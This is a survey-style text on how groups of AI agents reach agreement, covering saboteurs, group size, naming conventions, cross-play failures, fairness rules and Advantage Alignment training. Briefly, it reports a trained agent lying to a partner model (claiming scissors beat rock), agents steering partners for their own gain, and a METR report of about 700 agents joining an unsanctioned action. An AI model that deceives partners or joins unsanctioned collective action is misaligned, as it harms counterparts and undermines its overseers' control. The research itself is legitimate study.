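Berdoz and colleagues found that a single saboteur sharply reduced agreement among eight honest agents. Classical algorithms can guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) added filters from such algorithms to prompted agents. These filters, which are rules supplied by the designers, restored agreement when every agent could receive messages from all the others.

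### Reacting less in a larger group

Group size also changes how strongly each agent should react to a mistake. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used a game in which the players' guesses had to add up to a hidden number. Players couldn't communicate and learned only how far off their total was. If three players' total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the new total will be 60 too high. In a group of 17, the same reaction would make it 480 too high.

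The table shows the average number of rounds people and two prompted models needed when they were told the exact error. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds.

| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 4.34 | 5.02 | 10.34 |
| 4 to 7 | 8.72 | 8.40 | 14.64 |
| 10 to 17 | 11.05 | 12.00 | 14.75 |

Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, though only four groups of each kind had ten or more players. Some people made the task easier by keeping the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer players to coordinate. In games with exact feedback, 4% of people did this in small groups and 19% in large ones, but none of the language models did.

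The researchers then used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model to change its guess less often. They rewarded it for keeping its guess and giving a coherent reason, not for solving the game. Groups that sometimes kept their guesses often solved more games than groups that almost always or almost never kept them. Because the researchers chose which habit to reward, this doesn't show that agents would learn to coordinate if they were rewarded for solving the game.

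### Conventions in large populations

A population can also agree without a vote if its members repeat what has worked before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose one of ten names. The prompt offered each agent points for matching and listed its last five meetings, but did not mention that it belonged to a larger population. The researchers did not use these points to train the models.

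Populations of 24 agents settled on a single name, and three of the four models did so within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds, but the total number of meetings increased because a round includes more meetings when there are more agents.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of four language models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. To study much larger populations, it then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. Nearly all populations reached consensus, but their size affected which word they agreed on.

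In one test with GPT-4o, the same word won in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four population sizes and in practically all runs at the largest. Chance events early in a run can determine the outcome in a small population, but they average out in a large one, so the agents' shared tendencies determine which word wins. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, single Llama agents favoured one, but populations of six or more tended to settle on the other. For two other pairs, large Llama populations often failed to reach consensus.

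Population size can also affect how easily a convention changes. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures what share of agents must stubbornly use a new convention before the rest adopt it. As the population grows, this share can rise or fall before it levels off.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that some models could not reach consensus in large groups. Their agents chose between two equally good opinions. One agent at a time saw what all the others currently thought and chose again. If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, the probability of choosing the first was approximately

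½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. When everyone has the first opinion, m is 1, and an agent still switches with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, N × e^(−2β) must therefore be below about 1 for full agreement to be common. This requires β to be above (ln N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β fell once groups were large enough, even though larger groups needed a higher β to agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could reliably coordinate was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these limits are mainly of historical interest.

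The naming game probably had no such general limit because the tasks differed. An agent in that game remembered which names had matched, and each further match made it more likely to keep the winning name. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only a list of current opinions, which grew with the group.

### Group sizes tested with trained agents

Agents trained for a task can form conventions too. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) varied the size of groups trained by reinforcement learning. The agents established conventions and switched between them, even against their own preferences when coordination required it.

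*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural networks to communicate. Larger populations took longer to converge but reached about the same level of success after an average of 100,000 interactions per agent. Each interaction involves two agents, so this took 500,000 interactions in total for 10 agents and 50 million for 1,000.

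When agents' interests conflict, they can keep agreeing as the group grows even though their total reward falls. In Zhu and colleagues' public goods game, acceptance stayed near 100% at every group size, but free-riding cut the total reward from 99.7% of the maximum with two agents to 73% with ten. In Diplomacy, negotiators' advantage grew as more players could communicate, but the game always had seven players.

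*Dialogue Diplomats* (Bolleddu, 2025), a preprint, claims much better scaling, with agents trained by reinforcement learning reaching consensus in 94.2% of cases with five agents and 82.6% with 50. However, it doesn't define the task used for this comparison or give the number of runs or any margin of error. The results for five agents are also identical to those it reports for all scenarios combined. Another of its main claims is that negotiations took 37.8% less time than the average for the other methods, but its own figures give 33%. These problems make the preprint too weak to support any conclusion about groups of 50.

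Large numbers of agents can also act together outside such experiments. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unsanctioned action in July 2026.

The best measurements of how group size affects agreement come from prompted models with no conflicting interests. For trained negotiators, Zhu and colleagues measured acceptance and total reward with up to ten agents, and Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with up to eight. Neither climate study varied the number of regions. None of these experiments measured how an agent's gain from deviating changes as the number of trained agents grows, or compared pairwise deals, majority rules, single proposers and mediators at several group sizes.

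## Can separately trained agents agree with partners they have never met?

Separately trained agents usually cooperate when there is only one obvious way to do it. They often fail when several deals are reasonable, because each agent may have learned to expect a different one. Self-play hides this problem because agents that train together only need to settle on some convention or idea of a fair split, and they never meet a partner that has settled on another.

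Suppose A and B have to divide the book, the hat and the ball again. A's training partner always agreed to (9, 5), and B's always agreed to (6, 8). Both deals are Pareto-optimal and give the book to A and the ball to B, so they differ only in who gets the hat, which is worth 3 to each agent. If each agent insists on the deal it learned in training, they reach no agreement and both get 0.

Researchers can detect such failures with cross-play, which means pairing agents from separate training runs and having them play without further training. In a small test, two selfish contract negotiators trained by Sunder and colleagues agreed far less often than pairs that had trained together. Agents can also fail in cross-play when neither is greedy.

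### When fairness has more than one meaning

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without coordinating. It classifies games by whether the agents would favour the same equilibrium.

In a pure coordination problem, several equilibria are Pareto-optimal and the agents are indifferent between them, as with the robots choosing sides of a corridor. In a bargaining problem, the agents prefer different equilibria. Some bargaining problems are symmetric, meaning every pair of payoffs is also available with the roles reversed. If the choice is between (3, 2) and (2, 3), the agents can toss a coin that both can see. Each then has an expected payoff of 2.5, and every rule that treats the two impartially selects this solution.

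Asymmetric bargaining problems have no such obvious answer. Suppose two agents earn nothing unless they choose the same action. If both choose the first action, they earn 4 and 1, and if both choose the second, they earn 2 each.

| Rule | What it maximises | Recommended choice | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the payoffs | First action | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Lower of the two payoffs | Second action | 2, 2 |
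| Nash | Product of the payoffs | Coin toss between the two | 3, 1.5 |

Stastny and colleagues call such rules welfare functions. Normative disagreement occurs when separately trained agents follow welfare functions that recommend different outcomes. Some conflicts over a deal are not normative disagreements. If the options are (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second has a lower sum, a lower minimum and a lower product, so no impartial rule justifies insisting on it.

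With the book, the hat and the ball, only the utilitarian rule allows (9, 5), and it allows (6, 8) equally.

### Cross-play with two ideas of fairness

To measure the effect of normative disagreement, Stastny and colleagues gave agents two policies. One cooperates by maximising a chosen welfare function, and the other punishes the partner by minimising its reward. An agent switches to punishment when it detects that its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. To do this, it has to know the partner's rewards.

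Agents trained in separate runs typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in an ordinary coin-collecting game, where it is clear what cooperation means. In two asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they followed the same welfare function, and much worse when they didn't.

One of these games takes place on a grid with two kinds of coin. The agents can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, which benefits one of them more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the agents collect only cooperation coins. A rule that also penalises inequality lets the agent that benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

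The researchers scored each pair by both rules and kept the better result. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one rule, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. The rows show the rule of the agent in the first role, and the columns show its partner's rule.

| First agent's rule | Partner: total reward | Partner: total and equality | Partner: either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
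| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total and equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because of their roles. If the agent that benefits less follows a rule based on equality, it takes disagreement coins. Its partner, whose rule counts only the total, treats this as defection and punishes it. If the rules are swapped, each agent accepts less than its partner would allow, so neither punishes the other. Different fairness rules therefore cause trouble mainly when each agent's rule favours that agent.

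### Switching to the partner's rule

The last row and column of the table show what Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one rule. Such an agent starts with one welfare function from a list. If its partner seems to be following a different one on the list, the agent draws again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of the listed welfare functions would explain.

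Making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the simpler game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

The researchers built in this flexibility by writing the list of welfare functions and the procedure for switching between them. Reinforcement learning supplied only the policies for carrying out each rule. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including those in which agents that were supposed to maximise the total learned the equal outcome instead, so cross-play between unselected runs might have gone worse.

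Flexible agents are also easier to exploit. If A accepts either deal and B insists on (6, 8), they will agree on (6, 8). B's designer then has no reason to make B flexible, and A's designer can reason the same way about (9, 5).

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental. Suppose each deal is an equilibrium and each agent sticks to the policy for its own favourite. Neither agent can then earn more than it would by accepting its partner's favourite, because otherwise that deal would not be an equilibrium. So A can get at most 6 and B at most 5. To do better, at least one agent must be willing to give in, and its partner then gains by insisting.

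The result can be far below that limit. An agent may respond to the first departure from its rule by punishing its partner permanently. This doesn't reduce its reward in self-play, because no departure ever occurs, but two such agents with different rules will punish each other indefinitely.

### Allowing for the other agent's learning

Another approach is to give the partner a reason to cooperate. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that its own behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The first such method, LOLA, dates from 2018. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' network weights and V₁ is the first agent's expected reward, LOLA maximises

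V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the second agent's next learning step would make. Calculating the effect of that step is too expensive for large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced it with a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Let Aₜ be the agent's advantage at step t, meaning how much better its prospects are after the joint action than it expected, and let Bₜ be its partner's advantage. The method replaces Aₜ in the learning update with

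A*ₜ = Aₜ + β × γ × Sₜ × Bₜ

where Sₜ adds up the agent's earlier advantages, Σ γ^(t−k) × Aₖ over all steps k before t. The discount factor γ makes recent steps count for more, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

The extra term rewards reciprocity. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and the agent's advantage at the only earlier step was 2, so Sₜ is 1.8. The agent now makes a concession that has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. The agent's adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, so the concession becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage had been −2, the adjusted advantage would be −5.86, and the concession would become less likely.

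Duque and colleagues derive this term by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own reward and chooses actions more often when it expects more reward from them. By being generous after the partner has helped it, the agent makes helping more valuable to the partner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents behaved much like tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

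### What happened in the negotiation game

The researchers also tested the method on a simplified version of the item-splitting game of Cao and colleagues. Both agents saw each other's values, made one proposal each at the same time, and always received something. For an item worth v to it, an agent that asked for p while its partner asked for q earned

p × v / max(5, p + q)

with p and q between 0 and 5. Suppose there are two items, one worth 5 to A and 1 to B, and the other worth 1 to A and 5 to B. If both ask for 5 of everything, each earns 3. If each asks for 5 of its favourite and only 1 of the other, each earns 4.33. But an agent that asks for 5 of everything while its partner holds back earns 4.67 and leaves the partner with 2.67.

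Agents that learned from their own reward alone asked for as much as possible. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always asked for the maximum.

This was a cross-play test, in which agents from ten training runs of each kind played against agents from ten runs of every other kind. But training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues used the best-performing version from each run. The game also had an obvious cooperative solution, in which each agent takes what it values more, so the agents never had to choose between competing ideas of a fair split.

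The method may not help with that choice. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so if one pair of agents has settled on (9, 5) and another on (6, 8), the term does not push either pair to change. Stastny and colleagues found this problem with LOLA in the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). Separate runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and their agents failed to coordinate in cross-play.

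The strength of the extra term, β, also involves a trade-off. In a game where seven agents harvest apples that can run out, agents trained with a β of 2 earned the most together, but greedy outsiders exploited them. Agents with a β of 1 ate less sparingly and drove intruders away from their bushes. When five trained agents shared the apples with two greedy ones, those with a β of 1 did best. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the update for such groups, adding up the advantages of all the other agents.

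### Language models that reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then propose a division at the same time. Both learn the hands and proposals before the next round.

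If every coin goes to the player that values it more, the two average 50 points a round. If both ask for everything, they split the coins and average 27.5. The table shows average rewards per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own reward | Same kind | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on summed rewards | Same kind | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on summed rewards | Trained on own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
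| Advantage Alignment | Same kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners. They also took somewhat more than their share from partners that always cooperated, so their restraint depended partly on the threat of retaliation.

These results are weaker evidence about agreement between strangers than they seem. Piche and colleagues paired agents by training run, so an agent from run 3 met only partners from run 3. When both agents used Advantage Alignment, they had therefore trained together. Two of the eight runs also produced greedy agents, so only 15 of the 28 possible pairings between different runs (54%) would have matched two cooperative agents. Advantage Alignment also failed with another model, Olmo3, whose messages became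 malformed during training.

A harder test used partners that could learn. A Qwen agent trained for its own reward against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent learned to exploit the frozen model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A new agent trained the same way against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent retaliated against greedy proposals.

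An agent can also use opponent shaping to benefit itself at its partner's expense. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models steered learning opponents towards cooperation in some games and towards outcomes that favoured the shaper in others. An agent that keeps learning after deployment is vulnerable to this kind of steering. Freezing the agent avoids the problem, but lets partners train against its fixed behaviour.

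### Varied partners, a shared rule or flexible demands

Training with varied partners can keep an agent from relying on a single partner's habits. Piche and colleagues had their agents play half of their practice games against older versions of themselves. In a game where agents divide items without exchanging messages, this raised the average reward from 82.7 to 111.4, compared with 82.5 for agents that always asked for the maximum. Without the Advantage Alignment term, playing against older versions didn't help, and all the agents became greedy.

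Older versions of an agent may share its convention for what counts as fair, so they are a poor substitute for unfamiliar partners with different conventions. Training with a wider range of partners could prepare the agent for those differences, but it could also teach the agent to give in to partners that refuse to compromise, because a poor deal earns more reward than no deal. An unfamiliar partner could then exploit the agent by insisting on terms that favor itself.

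Designers could instead agree on a fairness rule beforehand, such as the Nash product. Their agents would then all choose (6, 8) if they knew each other's values and alternatives. But A could gain by lying about these. If A falsely claims to have another offer worth 2, the same rule selects (9, 5). The designers may also disagree about which rule to adopt. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), the first agent's owner would favour the sum and the second agent's owner would favour equality.

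An agent can make flexible demands without shared training or a prior agreement, and it can limit how much a stubborn partner gains from that flexibility. Suppose agent A proposes a deal worth 9 to itself and 5 to agent B. If B insists on a deal worth 6 to A and 8 to B, A gives in with probability p, and otherwise there is no deal. B gets 5 by accepting and an average of 8p by insisting, so accepting is better for B when p is below 5/8. A partner that learns how A behaves will then accept. But a partner from another training run may insist anyway, and it will end up without a deal more than three times in eight. A can reduce these failures by giving in more often, but if p rises above 5/8, B does better by insisting.
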